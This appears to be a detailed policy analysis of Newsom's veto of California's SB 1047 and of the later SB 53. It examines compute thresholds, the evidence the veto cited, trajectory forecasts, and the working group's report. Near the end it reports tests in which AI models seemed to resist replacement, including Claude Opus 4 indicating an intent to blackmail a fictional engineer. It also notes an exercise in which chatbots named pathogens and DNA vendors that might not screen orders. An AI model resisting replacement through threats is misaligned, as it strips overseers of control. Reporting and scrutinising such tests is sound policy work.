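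Epoch AI published two estimates in 2025. "Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average" compared open models of any size with the best models available. "Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year" covered only models that can run on a single high-end gaming chip, and found that they matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The "International AI Safety Report 2026" put the gap for leading open-weight models at less than a year.

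The estimate for gaming chips is the relevant one here, but it is probably too short. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small models may tune them to do well on benchmarks, so the gap in real use could be longer. Even if the gap is two years, a dangerous ability that first appears in a covered model would soon appear in models the bill did not cover.

This supports a weaker claim than the one in the veto message. The small models of 2026 may be as capable as the covered models of 2025, but the covered models will also have improved by then. A small model would be "equally dangerous" only compared with an older large one. That could still be very bad, because a pathogen made with a small model's help would be just as deadly even if better models existed.

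### The clause that Wiener removed

Early versions of SB 1047 addressed much of this in the clause on similar performance. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, the clause was meant to keep models "powerful enough to cause critical harms" within the law as training became more efficient.

The coalition called the clause uncertain and, in the same passage, objected that the definition was too narrow because it left out risky small models. Staff agreed that the definition was unclear, and Wiener promised to improve it.

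The critics were right about the wording. Before training, a developer would have had to predict how its model would do on unnamed benchmarks and compare that with a 2024 model that probably did not exist. Wiener could have named the benchmarks and set a minimum score for each, but he instead replaced the clause with the $100 million cost floor, as the California Legislature's text of 5 June shows.

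The floor protected start-ups, while the clause would have gradually drawn them in as training became cheaper. Opponents had demanded a clear definition and protection for small companies, and the June text provided more of both. Wiener had removed the only part of the definition that referred to capability after CalChamber's coalition called it uncertain. In its August alert, CalChamber objected that the bill continued to "fixate on computing power and cost rather than capability".

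CalChamber could consistently argue that the clause was too vague to obey and that the law was too narrow without it, and it thought the whole approach was "broken at its core". But its complaint about efficient models would be more convincing if it had proposed a clearer clause. In its May letter, it suggested waiting for federal standards instead.

The clause would not have covered specialised models because it measured general performance, and a genome model cannot answer questions about history or write computer code. To cover such models, Wiener would have needed something like the federal order's separate threshold for biology, with no minimum cost.

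### Everyday harm

The remaining claim is that small models do more damage because of where people use them. Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored whether a system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data". In a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes, Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana wrote that small models sometimes handle electrical grids or medical records, while large ones may only answer customers' questions.

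There was good evidence well before 2024 that smaller models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published "External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients", a study of software that hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They tested it on about 27,700 patients at one university hospital. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, but produced alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. It was a simple statistical model that would have cost almost nothing to train by the standards of SB 1047.

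Newsom was right that a model's size is a poor guide to everyday harm. A small model can contribute to deaths, while a far more powerful chatbot helps people with harmless tasks such as writing birthday cards. Small models were already doing damage when he said that dangerous ones "may emerge".

A faulty sepsis alert poses a different kind of danger from the one the bill addressed. It harms one patient at a time, and a hospital that checks its records can find the problem and switch the software off, whereas SB 1047 was about events that nobody could correct afterwards. Evidence that small models cause this more ordinary kind of harm does not show that they are "equally or even more dangerous than the models targeted by SB 1047" in the sense that mattered to the bill. A legislature can regulate hospital software and frontier models in separate laws, as Wiener had pointed out about deepfakes.

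### Does the claim support a veto?

Even if Newsom was right that some small models would become as dangerous as covered ones, it does not follow that he should have vetoed a bill about the covered ones. If the bill was too narrow, the obvious remedy was to widen it. Mowshowitz called it "Obvious Nonsense" to reject safety rules for large models because the rules did not apply to small ones, and he noted that Newsom had worried only weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect".

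Several others whom Mowshowitz quotes agreed. The journalist Kelsey Piper doubted that anybody in California believed this was Newsom's real reason, and thought it made sense to treat the most expensive models differently because this kept start-ups free of the rules. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, said Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough, or signed it and extended it later. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, pointed out that Nancy Pelosi had thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs, although his veto message treated the bill's exemption for small models as a defect.

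Much of this dispute is about Newsom's sincerity, which nobody outside his office can check and which doesn't affect whether his argument is right. His argument depends on his claim that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". An incomplete law is usually better than none. It is worse only if people relax so much that they lose more safety elsewhere than the law provides, or if its costs outweigh the risk it removes.

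Suppose, for illustration, that covered models account for 60 per cent of the total risk and smaller ones for 40 per cent, and that the bill would have cut the risk from covered models by a third. Total risk would fall from 100 to 80. A false sense of security would cancel this out only if it raised the risk from small models from 40 to 60, an increase of half. Newsom offered no evidence that the public, or the companies making small models, would have become careless enough to cause such an increase. If covered models account for only 10 per cent of the risk, the bill removes about 3 points, and an increase of about 4 per cent in the remaining 90 would cancel it. The argument therefore requires both dangerous small models and a good estimate of how the risk divides between small and large ones, which neither side had.

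Newsom's veto message suggests that he did not want SB 1047 extended to small models. In the next paragraph, he objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Across the two paragraphs, he argued that rules should depend on how people use a system and what risk it has been shown to pose, rather than on its size. Under that approach, a hospital would have duties when it relies on a small diagnostic model, while a shop that uses a frontier model to answer questions about refunds would have hardly any. CalChamber had made a similar objection, comparing the bill to holding the maker of an engine above a certain horsepower responsible for every dangerous vehicle that somebody might later build with it.

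Read this way, the argument is consistent, and it is convincing for everyday harm. The hospital knows which patients the model is assessing and can count the cases the model misses, but the developer may see neither. A regulator would learn nothing useful about the sepsis model from the amount of compute used to train it.

Regulating how models are used works much less well for weapons. A terrorist would not register as a high-risk user, and making a biological weapon is already a crime. By the time anyone can observe the use, it may be too late to prevent the harm. Somebody has to act earlier, and the developer is the obvious candidate for a general model, which can serve millions of purposes that nobody has chosen when it is released. Newsom's remark about basic functions also leaves out how the assessment worked. The bill required the developer to assess the model as a whole before release,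 not to meet a new standard each time a customer found a new use for it. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that people were already trying to commit the harms in the bill, and that the question was whether large models would make it "even easier and smoother". That explains his concern about large models but does not address whether small ones could be as dangerous.

Newsom could have made a stronger case by looking at the physical steps, as Lofgren and Eshoo had done. Someone who uses a genome model still needs DNA, and a DNA company that screens its orders can stop them whether the model cost $3 million or $300 million. Wittmann and colleagues showed that such screening has gaps, many of which the makers of the screening tools can repair. Rules for DNA companies would apply whether someone used a specialised, distilled or frontier model, and nobody would have to count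 operations. They would do nothing about cyberattacks, though, and Newsom did not propose them in the message. He could also have supported such rules and signed SB 1047.

Some of the bill's opponents also saw drawbacks in regulating AI by how it is used. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, warned after the veto that such rules could apply to everyone who uses AI. He cited California's state contractors, who already had to document every use of generative AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist who had called the bill's enforcement "chillingly vague", thought its opponents would regret rejecting a narrow bill if the next one applied to models of every size.

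SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, also relies on a compute threshold. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to the definition of a large developer, to avoid burdening small start-ups. This change applied the bill's main duties to fewer developers and did not extend them to small, specialised models from small companies. Newsom could fairly reply that an imperfect threshold does less harm in SB 53 because the bill demands less of developers than SB 1047 did. That reply would imply that his main objection was to how heavy SB 1047's duties were, not to the models it left out.

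## What evidence did the veto message cite, and what did it ask for?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he thought it lacked a basis in "empirical evidence and science", but he cited no study in his message. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gave the Senate one statistic, several predictions and two references to work that officials were still doing, in eleven short paragraphs. This is normal, because a governor has to give reasons for a veto but does not have to prove them. Still, he held the bill to a standard of evidence, so it is fair to ask how well his own claims meet it.

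### Reading the message in order

The message's opening summary of the bill contains a mistake. Newsom wrote that SB 1047 would create a Board of Frontier Models "to oversee the development of these models". In the enrolled bill, the board's main job was to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations. The Frontier Model Division would have overseen developers more directly, but Wiener had removed it from the bill in August.

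Newsom then said that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and praised the Legislature's other AI bills for responding to "current, rapidly evolving risks". He included threats to critical infrastructure among those risks. SB 1047 also listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as a critical harm, so he and Wiener agreed about that danger more than the veto suggests.

In the fifth paragraph of the veto message, Newsom asked whether the law should select models by cost and computation or by "the system's actual risks". The bill did some of both, since it set a size threshold and then required tests of the models above it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) later used SB 1047 as its example of rules for models and a Texas bill, HB 1709, as its example of rules for uses, but preferred rules for the companies that build frontier models.

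Newsom also wrote in that paragraph that AI capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace", but he gave no data for this claim about AI's trajectory. If true, the claim supported Wiener, who had aimed the bill at models more capable than any that existed.

In the next two paragraphs, Newsom made the claim about small, specialised models and complained that the bill ignored how people use a system. He then agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that there was a real problem to solve, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He therefore rejected one of CalChamber's main arguments, made in April, that the issue was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level".

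| Statement in the message | Kind of statement | Support that Newsom gave |
|---|---|---|
| California has 32 of the 50 leading AI companies | Fact | A number without a source |
| AI capabilities are growing at an impressive pace | Fact | None |
| Small, specialised models may become as dangerous as large ones | Prediction | None |
| The bill could give the public a false sense of security | Prediction | Its focus on large models |
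| Rules should consider where and how people use a system | Value judgement | An argument, without data |
| California should act before a catastrophe | Value judgement | None needed |
| The U.S. AI Safety Institute is developing guidance | Work in progress | The institute's name |
| State agencies are analysing threats to infrastructure | Work in progress | A reference to his 2023 order |

Near the end of the message, Newsom wrote that "endeavors like these", meaning the federal and state work, had led to the introduction of over a dozen AI bills that he had signed in the past month. This is doubtful because the results of the two projects he named mostly came too late. California legislators had to introduce most of the year's bills by mid-February 2024, but the state's first infrastructure analysis was due in March and the federal institute published its first draft guidance in July. Earlier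 work, such as a state report on generative AI from November 2023, may have influenced some of the bills.

### What "32 of 50" measures

Encina Advisors, the consultancy whose economic analysis CalChamber had published, credited the same figure to Forbes's "AI 50" list of 11 April 2024. Encina called the companies the "most promising privately-held" ones, which is more accurate than Newsom's "leading". Forbes compiled the list with two venture capital firms, choosing from companies that applied and judging them on their business prospects and use of AI.

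The list leaves out Google and Meta because their shares trade publicly, although both are Californian and were among the companies most likely to train a covered model. It includes many companies that build products on models made by others and would have had no duties under SB 1047. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many companies the bill would have regulated.

Newsom could have made his point better with the shorter list of seven companies that made the White House commitments. Five of them (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and OpenAI) had their headquarters in California. Citing them would have shown that one state's law could reach much of the American frontier industry, which is a reason for California to regulate, and to do so carefully.

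Newsom probably did not need Encina's paper to find the figure of 32 companies. When he issued his executive order on AI in September 2023, his office said that California had 35 of the top 50 AI companies. The drop to 32 came before any law like SB 1047 existed, and most likely reflects changes in which companies Forbes selected. It would be wrong to blame the drop on companies leaving, or to treat the 32 as companies the bill put at risk.

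### The federal institute

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. (The veto message calls the parent agency the "National Institute of Science and Technology".) Before the veto, the institute had published draft guidance for developers, "Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models", in July 2024 and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August to test their models before and after release. After the veto, it and its British counterpart published test results for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

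The institute published a second draft of its guidance in January 2025, the month President Trump took office. In June, his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre kept testing models, and published an evaluation of DeepSeek's that September.

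The Senate Judiciary Committee reported in April 2024 that the coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the state to wait for this institute's standards. If legislators had followed that advice, they would have been waiting for an agency that got a new name and purpose about eight months after the veto. Newsom could not have known this, but he could have seen the risk, because the presidential election was five weeks away and Republicans had promised in their July platform to repeal Biden's order.

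California could also have passed the bill and still used the institute's work. The March text required developers to follow applicable guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the enrolled bill still required them to consider guidance from the AI Safety Institute. Developers would have had to consider federal guidance as it appeared, and the state law would have remained in force if the federal work had stopped.

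### The state's own risk analyses

In September 2023, Newsom ordered state security agencies to analyse how generative AI might threaten California's energy infrastructure. On the day of the veto, his office announced that the Office of Emergency Services would extend this work to water systems within a year and to communications after that. He also signed Senator Bill Dodd's SB 896, which required the Office of Emergency Services to analyse AI threats to critical infrastructure, including those that "could lead to mass casualty events", and to give the Legislature a summary.

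The full energy analysis does not seem to have been made public. There is good reason to keep it secret, since a list of weak points in the power grid would help an attacker. But this means the public cannot check the analysis, just as it could not check Anthropic's unpublished tests.

The analyses could also answer only part of the question the bill raised. An engineer studying a water system can find out which controls an attacker could reach and how much damage would follow. But finding out whether next year's AI models will be better at attacking those controls than this year's requires testing the models.

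### What would an "empirical trajectory analysis" contain?

Newsom mainly objected that SB 1047 was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he said that Fei-Fei Li, who had been one of the bill's best-known opponents, and others would help the state develop an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models".

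Taken literally, the phrase means measuring AI over time. A useful analysis would record the resources that go into each generation of models and how each generation performs on the same dangerous tasks. It would also measure uplift and include a forecast with dates and a range of error, so that later results could prove the forecast wrong.

By September 2024, researchers had tracked training compute for years, but nobody had published a long series of comparable tests on weapons or cyberattacks.

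### Scharre's projection

Both long committee analyses quoted the best-known projection of this kind. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, estimated how much compute and money developers would use to train frontier models into the 2040s. He began with GPT-4, which had finished training in 2022 with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations at a cost of about $50 million, and applied growth rates that researchers had measured from past models and chips:

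- The compute used for the largest models doubled every 7.0 months.
- The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.1 years, or 25.2 months.
- Better training methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months.

Few companies publish what they spend on training, so Scharre calculated the growth in cost from the first two rates. Compute doubled every 7.0 months, or about 0.143 doublings a month, and cheaper chips accounted for about 0.040 of that. The remaining 0.103 had to come from higher spending, so the cost of the largest training runs doubled every 9.7 months.

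Spending cannot grow at that rate for long, because a single training run would cost $600 billion by 2033. Scharre therefore made a second projection, in which spending growth slows each year and chips stop improving around 2031.

| Year | Cost if trends continue | Compute if trends continue | Cost with limits | Compute with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 2.3 × 10^26 | $220 million | 1.8 × 10^26 |
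| 2027 | $3.6 billion | 8.0 × 10^27 | $1.2 billion | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| 2030 | $50 billion | 2.8 × 10^29 | $4.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^28 |

Even with these limits, frontier models in 2030 would use about 900 times as much compute as GPT-4. If training methods also kept improving, the effective compute would be more than a million times GPT-4's.

Scharre also projected that in early 2024 developers would reach the 10^26 threshold that SB 1047 had adopted, at a cost of about $155 million. He projected that training an equally capable model would cost around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. If Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model over the threshold, his date was only about a year early. He had warned that GPT-4 was an outlier, trained with ten times the compute of a typical large model of its time, and had said that he was extending trends, not making predictions.

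Scharre's empirical analysis of the trajectory of frontier AI was published the month before the bill's first hearing. It projected that models well above the bill's threshold were likely within a few years, and that cheaper models would then catch up quickly. But committee staff quoted only his recommendation that governments should regulate before harm occurs, so members didn't see the growth rates and projections behind it.

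Scharre's projection would not have completely satisfied Newsom, because it measures what developers put into models and could not predict whether a model a hundred times larger would help someone make a pathogen. Scharre wrote that the capabilities and risks of models trained with 10^26 operations were "entirely unknown", and that the federal government had chosen the threshold because it lacked information, not because it knew of particular hazards.

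The think tank that published the report was less careful in its press release, where it announced that AI models would be "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030" (CNAS, 2024). The report projects a million times the effective compute, which is very different from a million times the power. In the earlier example of a scaling law, where the exponent b is 0.05, a million times the compute would cut the removable part of a model's loss by about half. That might make the model far more useful or dangerous, but nobody could tell how much more from the increase in compute alone.

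### The interim international report

A second relevant document, the interim "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI", appeared in May 2024. Seventy-five experts led by Bengio wrote it, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Neither Newsom nor the staff who wrote the two long committee analyses cited it. Senate staff wrote their analysis before the report came out, but Assembly staff had about a month to add it.

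The experts expected that, if trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023, with training methods 3 to 20 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 120 to 2,000 times the effective compute. The range is wide because small differences in annual growth rates compound into large ones over three years.

They were much less sure what effect this growth would have. They thought progress in capabilities might be slow, fast or extremely fast, and disagreed about which was most likely. On biological weapons, they reported that the few available studies did not clearly show that existing models gave more help than the internet, and that researchers had done too little work to know whether the next models would.

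Both sides could find support in the report, supporters in the expected growth and opponents in the lack of evidence about harm. Above all, Newsom would have learned from it that a large international panel had recently looked for the kind of evidence he wanted and found that much of it did not exist yet. Filling that gap required new tests rather than a few more months of reading published research, and testing the most advanced models required the developers' cooperation.

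### Acting before a catastrophe, but only with evidence

Newsom wrote in the same paragraph of the veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and that he would not accept a law without an empirical trajectory analysis. Critics thought this was incoherent. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that Newsom had called for safety protocols while vetoing a bill whose main effect was to make developers of $100 million models write and follow them. Senator Wiener's office complained in a statement that, according to the message, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

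Newsom's position is easier to defend than they allowed. He could consistently refuse to wait for deaths and still ask for evidence, because measurements can reveal a danger before it kills anyone. Geologists can advise people to leave when they measure a volcano swelling, rather than merely because it could erupt. Likewise, a state could act when tests showed models getting steadily better at a dangerous task.

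He could also argue that a short delay would do little harm. Suppose that SB 1047 would have cut the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. A year's delay would then add $10 million in expected damage, not counting deaths. That might well be worth accepting if the year produced a much better law. A flawed law is hard to fix once companies and agencies have adapted to it, and California could pass a bill the next year.

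This defence works only if the annual risk is small and the evidence arrives during the delay. Newsom offered no estimate of the risk, and for the evidence he was relying on a federal office that tested models only with their developers' consent. By vetoing SB 1047's testing rules, he also gave up one way of getting the measurements he wanted. A good answer would have been that a lighter law would produce them too, without a ban on release or penalties tied to the cost of training, but he did not give it in the message.

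Wiener's reply was weaker on the evidence. His office said the bill was the work of "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" and called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". The advisers' reputations could not replace test results, which the committee analyses lacked. The bill was a reasonable precaution with little empirical support, and Wiener would have done better to defend it on those terms, as he had in the spring.

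Newsom wanted data on danger before the state imposed duties on developers, but he offered no data to support his own warning that the bill might curtail innovation. A legislature that required proof of a law's benefits but accepted guesses about its harms would reject almost every law about a new technology.

### The argument over evidence standards

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom had described his standard less formally at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He asked what the "demonstrable risks" of AI were and what the "hypothetical risks" were, and said he could not solve for everything. TechCrunch reported the remarks in "Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047" (September 2024).

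The distinction leaves out most of what people were arguing about. A risk can be likely before anyone has demonstrated it. "Demonstrable" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that someone has demonstrated the risk or that someone could. The Commerce Department evidently used the word broadly in 2025 when it gave biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. SB 1047 covered both dangers, and some opponents had dismissed them as science fiction.

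Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers then took up the question in "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" (2024), using the dispute over SB 1047 as an example of the field's disagreement over the evidence. They argued that policies that commit a government to more should require stronger evidence of risk, and warned that a major law passed without an understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted more research on risks, more openness from developers and better monitoring of AI systems in use. They also proposed that researchers and officials agree in advance on how policy should respond if particular capabilities or harms appear.

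Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to this reasoning in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025). They agreed that evidence is essential but thought a high standard of proof makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Researchers find it easier to measure familiar harms than unprecedented ones, and AI companies decide what outsiders may see. The paper compares calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s, which used similar language to delay regulation.

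The tobacco comparison is only partly convincing. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had published a report linking smoking to lung cancer, based on very large studies. Tobacco companies were asking for more research when the existing research was already strong. In 2024 nobody had comparable data on AI and mass harm, so a person could ask for more evidence in good faith. The point about access is more convincing. If the state regulates only when it has evidence, a developer that controls its model and test results can influence when regulation begins.

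Casper and his co-authors concluded that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, and listed 15 measures that would help. These include risk assessments by developers and independent parties, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, all of which were in SB 1047 in some form. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the trajectory of advanced models as highly uncertain and similarly advises governments to design rules that show them how the models are progressing.

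Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted more openness from developers, so the two groups disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Applied to SB 1047, Bommasani's principle would require little evidence for duties to test and report, because these commit the state to little, and strong evidence for a ban on release. Casper's would put the testing and reporting duties first. Either principle could have led Newsom to ask for a narrower bill and sign it. The two groups differed more about what a government should do if good evidence is slow to arrive, since Casper and his co-authors thought the delay usually favours the companies.

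### Lobbying as a rival explanation

Some observers doubted that evidence had much to do with the veto. The Los Angeles Times headlined its 2024 report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, and Lovely's account was titled "With Newsom's veto, big tech beats democracy". OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, CalChamber and nine members of Congress from Newsom's own party, including Nancy Pelosi, had campaigned against the bill. Newsom had also expressed concern about California's competitive position at the Salesforce conference.

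This shows that Newsom was under pressure, but not that the pressure decided the matter. The message fits either explanation. Newsom rejected the opponents' claim that regulation should be left to the federal government and promised to work on further legislation, which a governor who only wanted to please the industry had little need to do. On the other hand, he didn't say what result, from which test, would have persuaded him to sign, and someone whose main objection was a lack of evidence would normally specify what was missing. Newsom left that to the experts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he convened a working group after the veto to design a policy framework for frontier models.

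## Did California get the analysis the governor asked for, and what did it change?

Newsom did not get a trajectory analysis in any measurable sense. In their policy report, the experts he convened after the veto collected growing signs of danger and advised the state to make developers disclose more, but they made no forecast of their own. Wiener drew on the report for SB 53, a much lighter bill than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

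### The working group

Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Her co-leads were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They released a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

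The governor's office and the working group described the task differently. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) that the group focused on "an empirical, science-based trajectory analysis of frontier models". But Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that Newsom had asked for help developing an effective approach to using and governing generative AI, including suitable guardrails. A trajectory analysis would find out where the technology is heading, but the group mostly advised on policy, and it took no position on any particular bill.

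Li's leadership might have worried supporters of SB 1047, but the reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had both signed the professors' letter for the bill. Another reviewer was Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is often sceptical of claims about AI catastrophe. The group then received more than 60 public comments, at least a quarter of them from each of universities, industry and nonprofits. People on both sides therefore had a chance to object to the draft, though its reviewers didn't necessarily endorse it.

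### What the group counted as evidence

Bommasani and colleagues argued that a state can have evidence before it sees harm. For example, they wrote, nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive harm. They considered the science of testing AI too immature to rely on randomised trials, as medicine can, so they also accepted simulations, developers' own reports and historical comparisons.

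The nuclear weapons example shows that good evidence can come before harm, but it makes the evidence on AI look stronger than it is. Physicists had a well-tested theory for predicting what a nuclear weapon would do, while AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a model trained with ten times the compute will help a novice make a pathogen.

The group's main historical cases were the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1988 a student's runaway program infected 5 to 10 per cent of computers on the internet within a day, and many of the weaknesses it exposed remained as the network grew. Tobacco and oil companies publicly played down dangers they knew about. The danger was real in all three cases. To learn how often early warnings about a technology are right, the group would also have needed cases in which a feared disaster never came.

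The tobacco and oil cases are better evidence for requiring disclosure. They show that companies may hide what they know about their products, which is a reason to make AI developers publish their test results even if nobody knows what they will show.

The group also cited the Stern Review, a British government study that estimated that failing to act on climate change could cost 5 to 20 per cent of the world's annual output, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues recommended using such projections in AI policy but did not attempt any. California therefore still had no estimate of what an AI safety law would cost or how much damage it would prevent.

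### What the group concluded about catastrophic risk

The group relied on the January 2025 edition of the international report led by Bengio for its overall assessment. That report found established evidence of harm from scams, sexual deepfakes, biased systems and some other uses of AI. Bommasani and colleagues described the evidence on biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as "unclear but growing". Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, and others thought they might arrive within months.

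The group strengthened this part between March and June because developers had published new findings. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards. The group concluded that evidence of risks from weapons and loss of control had grown since its draft.

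These were mostly companies' judgements of their own models. The group also wrote that OpenAI's o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists", but the comparison came from a written test of laboratory problem-solving, not from laboratory work. Elsewhere in the report, the group warned that exam scores may be a poor guide to what a model can do in practice.

The group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk but did not estimate it for any model. Bommasani and Narayanan had already discussed marginal risk in their co-written paper on open models, which Lofgren cited against SB 1047.

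### How much of a trajectory analysis it contains

The working group's report has little of what a useful trajectory analysis would contain:

| Part of a trajectory analysis | What the report contains |
|---|---|
| Resources used in training | Two growth rates from the international report: compute grows about fourfold a year and training data about 2.5-fold |
| Scores of successive models on the same dangerous tasks | None, only separate company statements about different models |
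| Uplift | No figures comparing people with and without a model |
| Forecast | None of its own; it quotes OpenAI's expectation of crossing a risk threshold "in the near future" |

Fourfold growth in a year means compute doubles every six months. Scharre's projection, available before the first hearing on SB 1047, had used a doubling time of seven months, so Newsom learned almost nothing new about the growth of compute. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the international report's finding that experts disagreed about how fast capabilities were advancing.

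That answer was honest, and probably the best a panel could give in nine months without special access to the companies' models. But it means that Newsom, who had cited the lack of this analysis as a reason for vetoing SB 1047, signed SB 53 without it. He could still defend signing it on the principle Bommasani and Li had proposed in 2024, that lighter duties need less evidence.

### Thresholds, disclosure and the evidence dilemma

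The group's advice on thresholds was close to Heim and Koessler's. It thought compute might work best as a first filter, not as the only test. It also preferred laws that let officials replace the measure as well as change the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues described SB 1047's threshold as a training cost of $100 million but left out the 10^26 operations that a model also had to exceed.

They compared possible thresholds by when a developer can know the figure, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Developers can know a model's compute early, as Heim and Koessler had pointed out, but they get test results and user numbers only later. The most relevant measures of danger therefore come too late to trigger duties that apply during training, which is the best argument for keeping a compute threshold despite its faults.

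On disclosure, the group cited measurements from a 2024 index of major developers' openness. Companies scored an average of 31 per cent for information about how they reduced risks and 15 per cent for information about their models' effects on society. Bommasani, the group's lead writer, had helped create the index, but its scores were based on information that developers had supplied.

The group wanted developers to publish their safety practices and test results, and wanted outsiders to check them. It also recommended legal protection for independent researchers, because some companies' terms of use let them ban people who look for safety flaws. It thought developers should have to report serious incidents and users should be able to report them voluntarily.

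These proposals were the group's answer to the "evidence dilemma", the international report's name for the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting too long. The right choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be, so the dilemma alone does not favour either side. A disclosure rule reduces the harm of acting too early, because companies will have published some unnecessary documents if AI turns out to be harmless. It also gives the state a better chance of finding out in time if AI turns out to be dangerous.

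### What committee staff cited in 2025

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised the evidence dilemma on the first page of their July 2025 analysis of SB 53. They described the working group as Newsom's response to that dilemma and the bill as a way to carry out the group's recommendations.

Legislative staff had much better sources than in 2024. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection has 43 footnotes, compared with 13 and 10 in the two long analyses of SB 1047, and several cite experiments. In one, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics. The chatbots suggested four possible pathogens, explained how to make them and named DNA companies that might not screen orders. Staff also cited the drug-discovery experiment by Urbina and colleagues, and tests in which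 models seemed to resist being replaced.

Staff could have cited some of this evidence a year earlier, and their 2024 analyses were thin partly because they didn't. The drug-discovery paper came out in 2022, and the MIT exercise and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 came out in 2023, all before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

The experiments were also weaker than a busy legislator might think. The MIT exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, and nobody tried the instructions in a laboratory. Staff retold the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker without mentioning how much the researchers had helped the model. In July they wrote that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed the engineer" during a test. In September they changed this to say that the model had "indicated an intent to blackmail" him, which is more careful because the engineer was fictional.

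Staff asked the right question about marginal risk but answered it too confidently. They wrote, without giving a source, that a frontier model can guide a user in making "a previously unknown pathogen with deadly capabilities". None of the experiments they cited elsewhere had shown this. They also twice described 10^26 as operations per second, though it is the total number of operations in a training run.

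Staff gave members some of the trajectory figures that were missing in 2024. Citing the international report, they wrote that some models in 2026 might use about 100 times as much compute as those in 2023, rising to 10,000 times as much by 2030.

Both sides now quoted the working group. In his statement for the July analysis, Wiener wrote that the group had "emphasized the growing evidence for risk of severe harm", omitting the word "unclear". CalChamber and two other trade associations quoted the group's warning that small companies such as DeepSeek can build risky models. They said this supported their earlier complaint about "small but malicious models". But the group's warning was about small companies, and DeepSeek's R1 is not a small model.

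### SB 1047 and SB 53 side by side

Wiener made concessions on SB 53 too. In July, staff proposed yearly audits starting in 2030, but Wiener had removed them by September. He also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

| | SB 1047, as sent to the governor | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
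| Other size test | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
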